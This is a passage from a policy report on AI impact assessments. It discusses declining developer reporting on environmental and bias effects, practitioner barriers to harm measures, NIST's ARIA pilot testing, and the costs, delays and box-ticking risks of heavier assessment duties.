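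Reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined, from an average score of 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. The trend in reporting on bias is less clear. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models and only vaguely for its latest, but the average score across all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Each quarter includes only a few models, so these averages depend a good deal on which companies released models in that quarter.

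Ten interviews with developers suggest some reasons. One said "the environment has become a touchy subject", so companies prefer to report nothing. Another said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others pointed to a lack of staff and good methods, which new rules alone would not fix.

Reuel and colleagues scored how much developers reported, without judging whether the tests were sound. They also left out effects that depend on how someone uses a model, such as lost trust, inequality or changes to people's jobs. These include most of the harms that mattered in Thai clinics and Pittsburgh families' homes. A developer could therefore get a perfect score and still tell the housing association almost nothing about how the model would affect its tenants.

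The EU's rights agency found similar gaps among organisations that build and use complete systems (FRA, 2025). It reports that their assessments did not systematically consider fundamental rights, and that awareness of risks to those rights was still limited, though somewhat better than in 2020. The study used interviews in five countries, so it is better evidence of the kinds of gaps that exist than of how common they are.

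### Unused measures and government field tests

Researchers have published many tests for stereotyping and demeaning language, but the people who evaluate products often don't use them. Emma Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 such practitioners for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems* (2025). Some tests did not measure what the practitioners cared about or did not suit their products. Others would have been useful, but practical and institutional barriers kept practitioners from using them. Better tests would solve only the first problem, and twelve interviews are too few to show which problem is more common.

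Disabled people who tested a storytelling chatbot also objected to things that standard toxicity scores did not cover. A company that wanted to measure these things would have to build its own test, preferably with the testers' help.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, has tried to include real use in standard testing. Its ARIA programme, which began in 2024, tests the same application in three ways. Testers check whether it can do what its makers say, red-teamers try to make it break its rules, and ordinary people use it in a field test. The three tasks in the pilot were simple ones, namely discussing television programmes without giving away the plot, planning meals, and giving travel advice.

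NIST ran the pilot largely to try out the procedure. The pilot's main product was a scoring method that combines users' questionnaire answers with trained reviewers' judgements of the same conversations. The method can show where users and reviewers disagree, as patients and clinicians did about individual conversations in Google's trial of visit preparation. But a spoiled ending does little harm, and the people in the field test were direct stakeholders. The pilot is evidence that a government agency can organise all three kinds of test, but it gives little idea of whether they would catch serious harm to people outside the conversation.

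### The case against heavier duties

According to the amending regulation, the EU postponed its rules because technical standards and national regulators were not ready, and keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. A small organisation may have nobody who knows how to assess a system, and it may give up on a useful product if it has to hire a consultant.

Consultation itself need not cost much. The toolkit's two meetings take about three hours of each participant's time. Gadiraju and colleagues paid each participant a generous $450 for about that long. At that rate, ten people from each of three groups would cost $13,500, plus staff time, interpreters and payments to partner organisations. That is a small expense for a city buying software for all its residents, though a large one for a tenants' group. The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI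 (2025), suggests that consulting experts early on the EU's questionnaire would make the whole process more cost-effective.

Delay is a more serious worry. Full environmental impact statements in the United States took four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. An AI model would be obsolete long before an assessment that slow was finished. Delay can also hurt the people an assessment is meant to protect. In the Thai trial, the eye-disease model detected more sight-threatening cases than specialists did. At the trial's rates, it would detect 33 more people a year in a programme with 500 such patients. Some of those 33 could lose their sight if an assessment delayed the model by a year.

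This argument is strong when good evidence already shows that a system helps, but that evidence would often come from the assessment itself. In Thailand, researchers discovered and reduced the unnecessary journeys only while clinics were using the system. An organisation can also assess a system during a limited pilot, which gives some people the benefits early. A pilot is riskier if a mistake would do lasting damage or if, as in San José, the people affected object to the data collection itself.

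Critics also expect assessments to become box-ticking, and supporters share the concern. Data & Society warns that an organisation can complete its own checklist and show compliance without recording what anyone experienced. The EU's automated questionnaire could make this worse if staff accept its suggested answers. A longer form would probably not help. Publishing the answers, as Canada does, lets affected people point out errors, and requiring the organisation to reply would give it a reason to answer accurately.

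FRA accepts that simpler rules are welcome, but says they should not weaken fundamental rights in high-risk areas. It also argues that protecting those rights gives businesses legal certainty. That certainty depends on the rules staying the same. A company that prepared for August 2026 has now spent money early, while its slower competitors have sixteen more months to prepare.

An assessment's timing may matter more than its length. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many American state leaders work out how to use an AI system before asking whether to use one at all. A late assessment costs as much as an early one but can change much less. The housing association could run the toolkit's two meetings before it invites bids, then put the tenants' conditions in the contract.
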